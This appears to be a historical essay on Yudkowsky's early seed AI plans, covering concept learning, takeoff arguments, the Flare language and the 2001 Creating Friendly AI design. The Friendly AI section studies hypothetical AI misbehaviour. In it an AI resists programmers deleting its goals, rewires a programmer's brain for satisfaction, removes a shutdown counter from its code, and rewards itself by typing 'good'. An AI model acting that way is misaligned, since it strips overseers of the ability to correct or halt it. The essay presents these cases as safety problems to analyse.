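Yudkowsky's main worked example in the 2002 paper is the concept "five". His 2001 milestones use three billiard balls, but the steps are the same for both numbers.

Programmers first write the code for the simulated table and for the AI's billiard sense. This sense tracks each ball as a lasting object and groups nearby balls, but it does not count them. The AI then plays a series of games, which Yudkowsky called microtasks. In one, it sees four groups of balls, each beside a "button", and moves a ball of its own to touch one of the buttons. Another ball moves to signal whether the choice was right. The AI passes once it has chosen correctly ten times in a row, which would happen by luck about once in a million attempts.

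Suppose the correct group is always the one with three balls. Before the AI can discover this, it needs some simpler concepts:

1. Objects last. A ball does not vanish, or turn up in two places at once.
2. One object pairs with one other. Games with pegs and holes teach this, because a peg cannot fill two holes.
3. A pairing can be complete, with nothing left over.
4. Two groups match if every object in one pairs with exactly one object in the other and neither has any left over.

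The AI can now notice that every correct group matches one it remembers. It keeps the remembered group as its standard example of "three". To test a new group, it recalls the example, pairs off the balls one at a time and looks for leftovers.

At the thought level, this test produces a thought like "that group is three". The AI is already trying to work out how to pick the right button, so it attends to a thought that bears on that question. In deliberation, it then reasons that groups of three have been correct so far, that this group is three, and that it can choose this group by touching the button beside it.

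A programmer could replace this procedure with a counter a few lines long, but Yudkowsky objected that the counter would handle only the cases the programmer had thought of. It might count balls, but not groups of balls or the AI's own thoughts. Pairing is much slower, but the AI can take the procedure apart and change it. If it allows leftovers in the new group, it gets "at least three", and if it allows them in the remembered group, it gets "at most three". (The paper has these two reversed.) If it compares two new groups with each other, it gets "the same number as".

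The example explains what the AI has to learn much more clearly than how it would find the right idea. An AI with a hundred concepts that tried every combination of three would have 161,700 to test, and with a thousand concepts it would have about 166 million. Yudkowsky proposed arranging the games so that each new concept was only a small step from the last. If each step meant combining just two of its hundred concepts, the AI would have only 4,950 pairs to try. But the programmers would have to know the steps beforehand, and he acknowledged that preparing the games would take a great deal of their time.

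He also saw that the AI might pass the test without learning the concept. If it took a fixed time to examine each ball, it could learn to choose the groups that took a certain number of milliseconds to examine. Psychologists had already made a similar mistake when they thought that babies in an experiment were responding to the number of items in front of them. They later found that the babies were responding to the total length of the items' outlines.

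The largest gap in the design is how the AI would store its concepts. Yudkowsky proposed representing "red" by a central colour and a measure of how far examples spread around it, and numbers by the pairing procedure. He expected a good design to use many such methods, but he did not supply the general form that would let the AI recognise, imagine and learn any concept it needed. He called that "the fundamental challenge", and a programmer would have had to solve it before starting work.

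### The milestones of August 2001

*Milestones for GISAI* (General Intelligence and Seed AI), which Yudkowsky (2001) sent to SL4 on 5 August 2001, set out the order in which he expected the parts of the system to start working. First, each part would work alone. Then all the parts would work together to produce one "choreographed" thought. The programmers would choose this thought in advance and adjust the system until it appeared, using only general machinery and no code specific to that thought. Work would then continue on three tracks.

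| Track | Early milestone | Later milestone | Last milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Programmers write "three billiard balls" by hand | They delete it, and the AI forms it again where it is useful | The AI forms "number" by itself |
| Thoughts | The AI has a few fixed patterns with blanks to fill | It has enough patterns to express very simple plans | It combines concepts as freely as words in a sentence |
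| Deliberation | One planned scene triggers one planned thought | The AI runs through a planned sequence of thoughts | Real sequences occur, though still from simple patterns |

Yudkowsky thought the AI would probably finish the deliberation track first and the concept track last, and he expected the concept of "number" to be extremely difficult. Tic-tac-toe would be an early test. His optimistic guess was that the AI could learn the game once it had real sequences of thoughts, even if it still relied on a few fixed patterns and on number concepts that programmers had written. His less optimistic guess was that it would also need more patterns and need to have formed the concept "three billiard balls" by itself.

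A beginner can write a program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe, so an AI that played well would be impressive only if it had learned to play with machinery that nobody had built for the game. Outsiders would have to read the code to be sure of that. The list also has no dates. It sets out an order of work, but the Institute could not tell from the first few steps how long the rest would take.

Yudkowsky divided the project into three stages. In the first, programmers would work towards general intelligence, while the AI improved its own rules of thumb without understanding them, as Eurisko had. In the second, the AI would use its intelligence to understand its own design and rewrite itself in machine code. In the third, its skills would rise to human level, or it would get more hardware, until it reached the Singularity. He expected this last stage to be the quickest, because the programmers'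 work would by then be more like teaching.

He acknowledged that he had left a lot off the list. It doesn't cover how the AI would form and retrieve memories, how its senses would work, or how it would tell facts from things it had only imagined. Some of the missing work had to come before the first milestone.

In February 2002 Yudkowsky guessed that 80 per cent of the effort of building a seed AI would go into giving it general intelligence, 10 per cent into making it self-improving and 10 per cent into making it Friendly. He had been arguing since 1998 that the self-improvement, once under way, would be fast.

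### Why improvement would speed up near human level

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) used the first version of the design to answer More and the economist Robin Hanson, who had doubts about the step from human-level to superhuman AI. *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), a message from the same exchange, gives part of the reasoning. A more intelligent AI can make its own code more efficient, and so get more out of the same computer. But the computer might matter as much as the design, because with too little computing power the AI could get stuck at almost any level of intelligence, perhaps even one above human.

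Yudkowsky had already pointed out that evolution does not feed back on itself, and by 2002 he had made a similar point about human culture. People have accumulated knowledge faster and faster, but their brains have stayed much the same. In a seed AI, by contrast, each improvement could also improve the AI's ability to make further improvements.

He cautioned that a weak AI would be weak at improving itself, so human programmers would do nearly all the work in the early years. Nobody could start with an unintelligent program and rely on feedback to make it intelligent. He described self-improvement as "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". Progress would be slow for a long time and would speed up only when the AI became a competent programmer.

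He had several reasons to think this would happen at or below human level. Computers do not get bored, and they take single steps far faster than neurons. An AI might have a sense for code, which human programmers lack. Its owners could also buy it more hardware. The front part of the brain grew roughly sixfold relative to other primates over about five million years of human evolution, while computing power that doubles every eighteen months grows sixfold in under four years. In the August 2001 message, he said the hard takeoff would probably begin after the AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence but well before it equaled a human.

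His last argument was that if people could build an AI equal to themselves, that AI could surely improve on their code. He called it "the height of biological chauvinism" to think otherwise. The argument is reasonable, but it shows only that a human-level AI could improve itself, not that it would do so quickly. Human researchers had by then worked on AI for nearly fifty years without reaching human level.

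Suppose six programmers build an AI that is as good at the job as one of them and works at human speed. The team now has seven programmers, so the work goes one-sixth faster. If the AI works ten times as fast as a person, it will match the six humans combined when it is only 60 per cent as good as one of them. If it works at a tenth of human speed, it has to be 60 times as good to match them. So the rise could begin below human level or far above it, depending on how fast the AI runs.

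Yudkowsky's figures don't determine that speed. A processor that performed two billion steps a second was ten million times as fast as a neuron. But the brain's hundred trillion connections, each carrying 200 signals a second, make 2 × 10^16 operations a second, ten million times what the processor could do. He accepted that a brain had far more raw power than any computer of the time. He hoped that an AI could make up for this with its speed at single steps, but nobody knew how much of human thinking could be done as a series of fast single steps.

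Yudkowsky remarked that one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. Likewise, an AI somewhat more intelligent than its makers might find improvements that no number of them would have found, a possibility that simply adding up programmers misses. This is a good reason to expect a sharp rise above human level, but an AI still below that level would not have this advantage.

A sharp rise also requires the AI to get better at finding improvements faster than the improvements get harder to find. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI that looks for improvements by searching through possibilities could fail this condition, because it may need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain. He expected a more creative AI to avoid the problem, because its best ideas would open up new kinds of improvement, but he did not estimate how often that would happen. In a later paper, he described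 the returns from using improvements to find further improvements as an open problem. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) analysed how the limits of computation would restrict self-improving programs. The 2002 argument makes a sharp rise a serious possibility, but doesn't establish that it would come near human level.

### From an industry to a private team

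The three stages that the Institute now assigned to a private team were most likely the ones in the August 2001 message. In his note on the change of plan, Yudkowsky did not explain which part of the May 2000 design made him think a seed AI might need fewer resources, but the 2002 paper suggests an answer.

In the later design, ready-made content, such as the modules that companies were to have written, is a liability. An AI given a ready-made concept may be unable to take it apart, and it lacks the simpler concepts it would have learned along the way. If the AI has to learn concepts for itself, companies writing modules have much less to offer. The Plan had also relied on selling early versions as a programming tool, but by 2002 Yudkowsky considered that sort of AI "highly overrated" as a step towards anything more advanced.

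He also thought a small team could do the work in a different order from evolution. Evolution had produced very complicated animals first and general intelligence last. Programmers could begin with a complete mind that was crude in every part, then use whatever intelligence it had to help build the rest.

The saving in work depends entirely on how well the AI learns. The new plan assigned most of the industry's share of the work to an AI that did not exist. If the AI learned slowly, a few programmers would be left with a job that Yudkowsky had recently thought too big for any single project. The lower estimate also fits badly with his advice in the 2002 paper that AI researchers should assume the problem "is always harder and deeper than it looks", even after allowing for this rule. He may have become more cautious since 2000, but he did not go back to the larger plan.

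The Institute's forecast of 2005 to 2020, most likely 2008 or 2010, also dates from this period. It survives in second-hand copies that agree on the years but differ on the wording and origin. The copy quoted earlier places it on the Institute's website in October 2000. In the version on Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, Yudkowsky guesses when the final stage of the seed AI would be "going critical". The archive dates this version to 2001 and credits it to the safety design, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), by way of a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Institute may have published the forecast twice in different words, or one of the copies may be wrong.

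The archive lists 2010 as the predicted year, which is a little unfair because the forecast extended to 2020. But no seed AI had reached self-sustaining self-improvement by then either. A more basic weakness is that Yudkowsky did not connect the forecast to the design. The August 2001 milestones included no estimates of how long each would take. If the final stage was to come in 2008, the Institute had seven years to get from parts that did not yet work individually to a mind that could redesign itself.

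### What existed in 2002

O'Regan had also asked, in June 1999, whether Yudkowsky had started building the AI. Yudkowsky answered that he was designing a programming language first. He wanted ordinary software, even word processors, to improve in quality with more computing power, as Deep Blue and Eurisko did. People would then keep buying faster computers, and programmers would learn the kind of programming the AI needed.

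By April 2002 the institute still had nothing to test. Neither the August 2001 milestones nor the 2002 paper reports an experiment or a working component. In the paper, Yudkowsky predicted how the AI would handle the sentence "This sentence is false". It would repeat the same thoughts at first, then notice the repetition, and finally work out why it was happening. He added that "we won't know whether it really works this way until we try it."

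The Institute was building the programming language Flare, on which formal work had begun two weeks before Yudkowsky posted the milestones. Under the Plan, Flare had been the first step toward the AI. In the August message he called it a necessary tool but said it had "nothing to do with" the milestones. In the 2002 paper he wrote that good programming tools "help with AI development but do not help with AI".

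## The Flare programming language, 2001 to 2003

Flare was the first part of the January 2000 plan to get its own team of programmers. The Singularity Institute (2001) described it as a proposal for the first "annotative" language, in which a programmer can attach a note to any part of a program or its data without disturbing what is already there. The Institute hoped that this style would succeed object-oriented programming, which organises a program around objects such as customers and invoices. It argued that people constantly note facts about things and use them later to make decisions, so a language that worked the same way would be closer to human thinking.

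The design relied on XML, in which each piece of information sits between a pair of labels and can contain further labelled pieces, or elements. The Flare project's *Idioms of Flare* has this example of a person with two arms and two legs:

```
<human><arms>2</arms><legs>2</legs></human>
```

The designers wanted to store programs in the same form, with an element for every procedure, variable and addition operation. Ideally they would also store the state of a running program this way, including its values and unfinished steps.

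The computer would store a program as XML, called FlareCode, but programmers would see and edit it as FlareSpeak, a text form that looked much like Python. An editing program would generate the FlareSpeak from the FlareCode each time someone opened a file, and convert any changes back. One programmer could therefore see the keywords in French while a colleague saw the same program in English.

### An annotated object

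Suppose one programmer has written a module called "people", which defines what a human is, and another is writing a module called "society", which needs to record social status. In the project's example, a man called Bob has a status of 19. The second programmer would write this line of FlareSpeak:

```
bob%society.status = 19
```

Putting the project's fragments together gives roughly this FlareCode:

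```
<human>
  <name>Bob Smith</name>
  <arms>2</arms>
  <legs>2</legs>
  <p-society><status>19</status></p-society>
</human>
```

The label that begins with "p-" marks a "plane", a compartment for one module's notes. If code in the "people" module listed Bob's properties, it would find his name, arms and legs but skip the plane. If an airline's module also gave Bob a status, that note would go into another plane, so neither note would overwrite the other.

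A programmer could also attach a note to a single number, or to another note. For example, a note on Bob's arms could make the computer run a procedure whenever their number changed. In Python, a programmer could add a property called "status" to Bob, but this would overwrite any status he already had, and the programmer would have no simple way to attach a further note to the 19. The Institute accepted that people could imitate Flare in Python with enough work. It compared this to imitating C++ in the older language C, because only code that followed the same home-made rules could work with the result.

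### Why it might help an AI

The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) lists three uses for a program that can work on programs: writing code, understanding it and modifying it. Its example of the second is a search for every place where a program adds three to a number, multiplies the result by nine and stores it in an account. This is awkward in ordinary program text because people can write the same calculation in many ways. In FlareCode, the search would look for an addition inside a multiplication inside a storage instruction.

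The third use was the one the Institute wanted for its AI. To improve a function, a small piece of a program that does one job, the AI would go through these steps:

1. Read the function's FlareCode and the notes on it, including any rule it must obey, such as not changing anything outside itself.
2. Change the FlareCode.
3. Run the new version and reject it if it breaks a rule.
4. Compare its performance with the old version's, using tests stored in another note.

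Flare would also let one part of a program watch another part run in slow motion, although the designers did not expect the first version to include this feature. They thought all these features would matter most at the beginning, when the AI would not be intelligent enough to understand machine code. They also did not want the AI's programmers to have to become compiler experts. In August 2001 Yudkowsky still expected the AI to start out in Flare and later rewrite itself in machine code.

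The Institute attributed "nine-tenths, maybe ninety-seven hundredths" of self-improving AI to cognitive science, the study of how minds work, and very little to the programming language. That seems right, because FlareCode would show an AI that a line adds three to a number, but not why the programmer wanted three or which changes were worth trying. Suppose an AI is choosing among ten options at each of several points in a program, and Flare cuts the time for one trial from a minute to a second. The AI can now make sixty times as many trials, but each extra point multiplies the number of combinations by ten, so it can search fewer than two more points in the same time.

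### The argument with LISP programmers

AI researchers already had a language for programs that work on programs. LISP, which dates from the 1950s, stores both programs and data as lists. Yudkowsky's objection was that an item's role in a list often depends on its position. In LISP, `(plus 2 2)` adds two and two. If a program puts a note at the end of that list, LISP will treat the note as a third thing to add. In FlareCode the same sum would look like this:

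```
<add><left><num>2</num></left><right><num>2</num></right></add>
```

Here the labels fix what each number is for, so a note in its own plane would leave the sum alone.

In June, Yudkowsky (2001) added in *Flare vs LISP* that a LISP programmer could not easily give "sentence" one meaning in an object about a prison and another in an object about a speech. This was at best half right, because Common Lisp, the standard version, has packages that keep different modules' names separate. In *Goals of Flare*, which is most likely also his work, the author admits having no experience with LISP.

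Samantha Atkins, who had asked Yudkowsky for evidence of his plans that January, knew LISP much better. She argued in July that she could attach richer notes in LISP than in XML, and have them adapt to their context. LISP programmers could also build a new language to fit a problem, and they had done most of the work on programs that change themselves. XML's designers meant it to carry data between systems, not to express procedures. She also thought XML would be too rigid for relationships other than one thing containing another, and that converting FlareSpeak to XML and back would waste computing time.

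Yudkowsky had already told Atkins that by XML he meant a tree of labelled parts, not a text file with angle brackets. In his next reply, he wrote that the computer would run this tree directly and would need FlareSpeak only when a person was looking at the code. Flare would also have references, which let one element point to any other, so it could represent networks as well as hierarchies. These were good answers to her points about speed and rigidity, but he did not really answer her main point, that LISP could do the same job. He replied that in LISP "it takes work to enable annotation as a special case", while in XML annotation was universal.

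The disagreement was about how much that universality was worth. A LISP programmer can label the parts of a list, as in `(add (left 2) (right 2) (note "checked"))`, and write a short program that uses the labels and ignores the note. This works as long as everyone who handles the list follows the same convention. Flare would have made the convention part of the language, which is an advantage when the programmers don't know one another. The Institute's ideal was that someone could put twenty modules by twenty people who had never heard of one another into a folder and have a working application.

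That ideal suited the January 2000 plan, which called for thousands of outside programmers, but the private team that had since replaced them could simply agree on a convention. The AI would still have benefited from being able to annotate its own code, but LISP could have provided that ability with much less work than creating a new language.

In the exchange with Atkins, a list member who signed as Reason also made a practical case for XML, arguing that it was popular, so plenty of developers might work on Flare for free. The programmers who knew most about self-modifying code were unimpressed. That August, in *Representing code as XML*, Conley (2001), a LISP beginner, asked an online group of LISP users whether Flare would make any AI task much easier. Wade Humeniuk replied that it would make such tasks harder. Erik Naggum advised learning Common Lisp first and looking at Flare again in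 a few years, if it had not fizzled out.

Kaz Kylheku gave the most specific criticism. In LISP, he wrote, the text on the screen and the structure inside the computer are almost the same, so a program can rearrange code freely and a person can always read the result. FlareSpeak and FlareCode differed from each other, so a program might build a structure with no equivalent in FlareSpeak. For example, the heading of a "for" loop in C has three parts, and if a program added a fourth, it would be unclear what the editor should display.

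The Flare project required editors to display every legal piece of FlareCode, but it let early editors fall back on raw XML for anything they couldn't translate. Kylheku had guessed that there would be such a fallback and called it a cop-out. It would have been a particular nuisance for the Institute, since an AI experimenting with its own code would probably produce many structures that no human programmer would write.

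### A volunteer project

Some readers of the Plan worried about Flare before the project existed. In a message that Brian Atkins answered before the end of May 2001, Adrian Tymes wrote that without specifications it was hard to see how Flare would solve the problems the Plan said it would solve.

The Institute published its first informal description of Flare that July. On the 16th, in *PROJ*, Yudkowsky (2001) invited programmers to read it and asked whether anyone wanted to be "the Larry Wall of Flare", a reference to Perl's creator. There was no money for the job. A programmer in Atlanta had offered to lead the project as a part-time volunteer, but Yudkowsky said he had promised nothing and others could still apply. He acknowledged that living in Atlanta was a significant advantage, because meeting in person would let him write down less before handing over the design.

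The project got a page on SourceForge, an open-source software host, on 20 July. Three days later the Institute formally launched the project under Dmitriy Myshkin. In his acceptance statement, forwarded in Yudkowsky's *Fwd* (2001), Myshkin wrote of the "great challenges" of getting people to accept a new language, but was confident that Flare would be useful in practice. KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001) reported the launch the next day.

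The Singularity Institute (2001) wrote on its status page that it was working on the design and hoped to write "our first line of code in late August". Myshkin answered only to the board of directors, not to Yudkowsky or any other individual at the Institute. Flare would be free for anyone to use and change, under the same licence as Python.

The Flare project later listed a team of five. Myshkin was project manager, Yudkowsky was responsible for specifications and architecture, Mike Li was senior architect, and Michael Baj and Richard Walker were software engineers. The same page includes thanks to a company called ePoet.com for the address flare.org, which the Institute obtained on 21 December 2001, according to Timelines. The project therefore still listed a team about five months after the launch.

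### What the team produced

Most of the project's surviving work is long design documents. Flare was to have two-way references, so that a program could list everything that pointed to a given object, and rules that the computer would check as the program ran. It was also to let several processors work at once and let objects inherit properties from chosen "parents". The designers graded features by level, with essential features at Level Zero. A Level Nine adaptation would be "something on the order of a small embedded AI".

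Many basic questions were still open. The Flare project warned in one document that "none of it should be considered final", and the document's author was still working out whether expressions and methods needed types of their own. This was a large gap because Flare's main attraction was that programs could handle pieces of program as data. Even the notation for Bob's status inside the "society" module varied between `%.status` in the Institute's overview and `.%status` in *Idioms of Flare*.

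It is less clear how much code the team wrote. The project's SourceForge page called Flare "a powerful new programming language", but the Institute had explained in its overview that it sometimes wrote about Flare in the present tense "even though no implementation of Flare exists", because the future tense was awkward. Neither the design documents nor the SourceForge page mentions a working interpreter, the program that would have run Flare code. The engineers may have written part of one, but there's no good evidence that anyone ever ran a Flare program.

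The Institute officially cancelled the project in 2003. Timelines gives no reason, and no explanation from the Institute has turned up. A shortage of time and money may have been the reason, since the team began as unpaid volunteers and the Institute lost its main source of funds in November 2002.

Another likely reason is that nobody needed Flare yet. The Institute had expected from the start that the language would not be ready when work on the AI began, so it planned to write the first version in Python, in a style that imitated Flare. Work on the AI could therefore begin without Flare, and until it did, the Institute had no program of its own to write in the language. Outside programmers had little reason to adopt Flare either, because they already had Python and LISP.

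### What the failure is evidence of

Flare was supposed to be the easiest project in the Plan. The Plan's schedule, counted from the launch in July 2001, called for the first release of Flare Zero by July 2002 and a version stable enough for AI work by July 2003. There is no sign that the team met the first deadline, and the Institute gave up on Flare around the time of the second.

The comparison is a little unfair to the Plan, which had budgeted for a paid programmer working from a design that Yudkowsky had finished and handed over. Myshkin was a part-time volunteer working from an unfinished design that Yudkowsky was still developing alongside him. The design had also grown beyond the cut-down Flare Zero.

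A small team can produce a programming language. Larry Wall wrote the first version of Perl largely by himself, for work he needed to do, and added to it as people used it. The Flare designers wrote about features for years of future growth before they had a version that could do simple arithmetic. They might have done better to build little more than the annotated Bob and see whether anyone found it useful.

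The cancellation is very weak evidence of how hard it is to build an AI, because unpaid language projects often fail and would do so whether AI was easy or hard. Suppose someone thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to be very hard or fairly easy to build, and gave such a project a 90 per cent chance of failing in the first case and an 85 per cent chance in the second. After the cancellation, they should put the chance that AI is very hard at about 51 per cent. Even that small change may be too much, because the Institute itself assigned at most a tenth of the problem to the language.

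Flare is better evidence about the Institute's ability to estimate its own work. It was ordinary software of a kind that others had often finished, and Yudkowsky had been thinking about it since at least April 1999. He still misjudged either how long it would take or how soon he could find someone to pay for it. Either mistake would matter more in the later stages of the Plan, which were much less familiar and needed far more money.

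## Creating Friendly AI, the safety design of 2001

Yudkowsky spent much of early 2001 on a book-length account of how to make a seed AI benevolent. The Institute published it as *Creating Friendly AI* on 15 June, about five weeks before it launched Flare. In it, he ruled out safeguards that would work only if the AI had limited intelligence or believed something false, since self-improvement would eventually defeat any such safeguard. He also assumed that nobody could hold the AI by force, so the AI had to want to be Friendly.

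He did not expect the AI to rebel, because he thought selfishness and resentment came from human evolution and an AI would have neither unless somebody put them there. He worried instead that an AI would sincerely pursue the wrong goal because its programmers had made a mistake, which he thought was nearly certain. He therefore wrote little about lists of right and wrong actions, and much more about how an AI could find out that its goals were wrong and want to correct them.

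### One goal at the top

The AI would have a single ultimate goal, Friendliness, and would value everything else only as a means to it. Suppose curing a disease is worth 100 points, and the AI estimates that a faster version of itself would have an 80 per cent chance of finding the cure. It would then value the extra speed at 80 points, or at zero if it learned that speed would make no difference. Programmers would not need to write a rule against pointless or harmful self-improvement, because the AI would not value self-improvement for its own sake.

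Yudkowsky expected programmers to spoil this arrangement with shortcuts. They might make self-improvement a second ultimate goal so that a young AI would work on improving itself instead of spending all its time helping the people nearby. He told them to work out why they wanted this and to give the AI that reason, which was that a more capable AI could do more good later.

His working account of Friendliness centred on people's own wishes. The AI should not cause pain, death or change that someone did not want, and should try to do what people asked. He proposed basing the final definition on the emotions and ways of thinking that all humans share, rather than on the programmers' personal opinions. He expected that when the AI added everyone's wishes together, selfish wishes would cancel out, because each person favours somebody different, and altruistic wishes would reinforce one another.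 He gave no method for adding them, and replaced this account in 2004 with *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.

### The programmers' word as evidence

An AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to stop anyone from changing them. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI has three goals and its programmers want to delete one. If it lets them, its future self will pursue only two of its three current goals, so it resists. It would resist even if the third goal had got in by accident.

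His remedy was to have the AI treat "Friendliness" as the name of something outside itself that it knew only imperfectly, and treat the programmers' statements as evidence about it. He called this "external reference semantics".

He worked through the probabilities for an AI that is 90 per cent sure some action is Friendly. It expects the programmers to object to nine unFriendly actions in ten, but to only one Friendly action in ten thousand. In 100,000 such cases, the programmers would object to 9,000 of the 10,000 unFriendly actions and to nine of the 90,000 Friendly ones. An objection therefore raises the chance that the action is unFriendly from 10 per cent to 9,000 in 9,009, or 99.9 per cent.

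This result depends on the AI expecting very few false objections. If the programmers wrongly objected to one Friendly action in ten, the same objection would leave the AI with even odds that the action was Friendly. Yudkowsky therefore told programmers never to lie to the AI or exaggerate how sure they were. He also saw that the AI's trust in the programmers would be circular, since it would have learned from them that programmers were reliable. The AI could check their record on ordinary facts. But if it caught them lying about something basic, it would have reason to doubt nearly everything they had told it, and the code they had written.

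Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has only an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. The AI can improve those odds by learning where the description is wrong, so it has a motive to make sure the programmers can still tell it.

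### Errors the makers put in

Treating statements as evidence would not help if the mistake was in how the AI handled evidence. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to see its whole design, including its code, as the work of people who had intended to build something and might have made mistakes. He called this "causal validity semantics".

The AI's first lesson would be about a typing error. A programmer would type "You have been Fierndly", correct it, and explain that a finger slipped. From this the AI would learn that the programmer had intended to type something else and that something had interfered. The programmers would then teach it about instructions based on false beliefs, and later about mistakes in their own moral reasoning. After these lessons, the AI could in principle notice that a line of its own code did not do what the programmer intended, and change it.

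The AI would also learn the principles behind the programmers' answers. Yudkowsky imagined someone proposing that requests from people whose surnames end in "p" should count half as much. Most people would reject this because they expect a reason for treating people differently and see none here. An AI with the same expectation could reject arbitrary rules, including any its makers had slipped in.

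His fullest example of a mistake is an imaginary conversation, which he wrote in four versions. A programmer tells the AI to love its "mommy and daddy", and the AI takes this to mean that it should turn the universe into copies of them.

1. **The AI is certain of its goal.** The programmer protests and tries to change it. The AI refuses, because a changed goal would lead to fewer copies.
2. **The programmers have patched the AI to care about their satisfaction with its goals.** It gives up the copies and decides to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction.
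3. **The AI understands that its goals should reflect what a sane programmer would want.** It accepts the correction, but it has already transformed the Midwest.
4. **The AI also doubts its goals before it acts, and has practised on similar problems.** It misreads the instruction in the same way. Then it remembers that it has been wrong about goals before, and that a ten-second delay costs far less than destroying the Midwest by mistake. It asks, and the programmer says no.

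The last version does not rely on the AI understanding the word "love". If a short delay subtracts one point and destroying the Midwest by mistake subtracts a billion, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in a billion.

But the AI has to know that there is something to lose. In the story, it mistakenly interprets the Midwest as only material for making copies, and it hesitates because the programmer had discussed this kind of case with it earlier. A mistake about something nobody had thought to discuss might not look harmful to the AI, and then it would have no reason to ask. Yudkowsky hoped that a more intelligent AI would understand people well enough to fill such gaps, so this safeguard would be least reliable early on, when the AI understood little.

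### Controlled ascent

Yudkowsky proposed a "controlled ascent" in case an AI started improving quickly before it had learned enough about Friendliness. The AI would stop improving itself and wait for its programmers to catch up.

The simplest form was a counter. If the AI normally made 1,000 improvements a day, the programmers would check its work and press a button to approve them. The program would respond as unapproved improvements built up:

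| Unapproved improvements | Response |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | The programmers receive an early warning |
| 50,000 | The AI stops trying to improve itself and calls the programmers |
| 51,000 | The AI saves its state and shuts down |
| 51,050 | Separate emergency code shuts it down if it has not done so |

At the normal rate, the programmers could take two weeks' holiday and return to find only 14,000 improvements. If the AI began improving a thousand times faster, it would reach 50,000 in 72 minutes. Yudkowsky wanted the program to check the count after every improvement, because an AI on a fast computer could improve a great deal in an hour.

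He admitted that a counter measures the number of improvements, not their quality. This is a serious weakness because improvements compound. If each one made the AI a millionth more capable, 50,000 of them would make it about 5 per cent more capable. If each made it a ten-thousandth more capable, the same number would make it about 148 times as capable, and the AI might be beyond anyone's control before the alarm sounded.

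A more advanced AI could also find the counter in its code and remove it as a fault, so it would have to accept the reason for stopping. The reason was that too much unsupervised change might make its future self unFriendly. Yudkowsky noticed that an AI which fully understood this would usually understand enough about Friendliness to improve safely at any speed, so the pause would mainly help an AI that trusted the programmers without fully understanding the reason. He called the counter a makeshift measure and wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during a controlled ascent.

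Yudkowsky still thought every self-improving program should have one. He pointed out that when Lenat switched on Eurisko, people were safe only because it could not take off. He considered the risk tiny, but compared it with the fear during the Manhattan Project that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists had calculated whether that could happen, but as far as he knew, nobody had asked whether Eurisko could take off.

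### What a programmer could have built

The counter was the only device that a competent programmer could have written in 2001 from the description alone. It needed only some thresholds, an alarm and a definition of an improvement. That definition was easy to write for a program like Eurisko, which created and adjusted separate rules.

The AI would have a single goal, and it would choose between actions by Yudkowsky's rule of weighing each outcome's value by its probability. A program with a small set of possible outcomes could use this rule directly. Yudkowsky warned that a working mind could never examine all the outcomes and so would need a much messier version, which he left to the mind's designer.

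Treating statements as evidence is harder than the arithmetic suggests. Yudkowsky thought that programmers could add this ability to any existing AI that stored its goals explicitly, but he warned that they could easily build an imitation instead. Suppose a program stores a number beside each goal and raises it whenever someone types "good". The programmers may call the number a probability, but it could equally be a measure of how strongly the program pursues that goal, and a clever program might learn to type "good" to itself. To avoid this, the program needs some concept of a person who is typing and who knows about something beyond the keyboard. No program of the time had such a concept, and the book does not explain how to write one.

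No programmer could have implemented the method for correcting design errors. The AI would have had to understand where its code had come from and judge which influences on that code were "valid", a word that Yudkowsky explained only through examples. He admitted to being "slightly shaky" on what should justify the first judgement in the chain. He concluded that an AI with all these features could handle any moral problem a human could, but he described this conclusion as recent and very tentative.

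Yudkowsky did not think the Institute needed the whole design at once. The AI would have to treat its goals as uncertain by the time it could resist a change to them, and understand errors in its design by the time it understood the design. The Institute could fill the gaps as it went, provided that it always stayed ahead of the AI. The parts ready in 2001 suited a weak AI, and the parts that would have to work during a hard takeoff were the vaguest.

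### The Webmind test

Goertzel's company, Intelligenesis, might have tried some of this on a working system. It had by then renamed itself Webmind, after its program. After Yudkowsky visited, Goertzel asked him for a paper on how to make the program Friendly with its existing architecture. Yudkowsky put aside all his other work and delivered the paper, with diagrams, in about a week.

The company then collapsed. On 19 April 2001, Yudkowsky blamed Murphy's Law for taking away "the potential test case we were cultivating". Goertzel had asked for a paper but, as far as Yudkowsky's message shows, had not promised to build what it described. An attempt would still have been useful, because Yudkowsky would have had to turn his ideas into changes to somebody else's code. It could have shown whether a real program could treat its goals as uncertain without falling into the imitation he had warned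 about, though it could not have tested the design in a hard takeoff, since Webmind was nowhere near one.

Yudkowsky mentioned the episode while explaining to impatient supporters why Flare had not started. The Institute's only full-time worker was busy with Friendly AI, and he said Flare would have to wait for someone to run it full-time. The Institute had no AI of its own, so after Webmind closed it had nothing to test the safety design on.

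### A tenth of the effort

In February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that Friendliness would take only 10 per cent of the effort and general intelligence 80 per cent. He was replying to Simon McClenahan, who had suggested that Friendliness and self-improvement were separate applications to build on top of a general AI. Yudkowsky answered that a seed AI needed all three.

On these figures, a safe seed AI takes only one-ninth more work than an unsafe one. If the Institute had needed six years from that date, finishing in early 2008, and had spread its effort evenly, Friendliness would have taken about seven months. A rival who ignored safety would have finished only seven months earlier, so the Institute could do the safety work properly and still hope to finish first. With this estimate, Yudkowsky could also keep the old target dates after he began to take safety seriously.

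The conclusion changes if Friendliness is as hard as general intelligence. The total work rises from 100 units to 170 and the time from six years to just over ten, so the Institute finishes in 2012. The careless rival still needs only 90 units and finishes nearly five years earlier. Someone could therefore accept Yudkowsky's account of how to build an AI, and how soon, but reject his schedule because they disagree about how hard Friendliness is.

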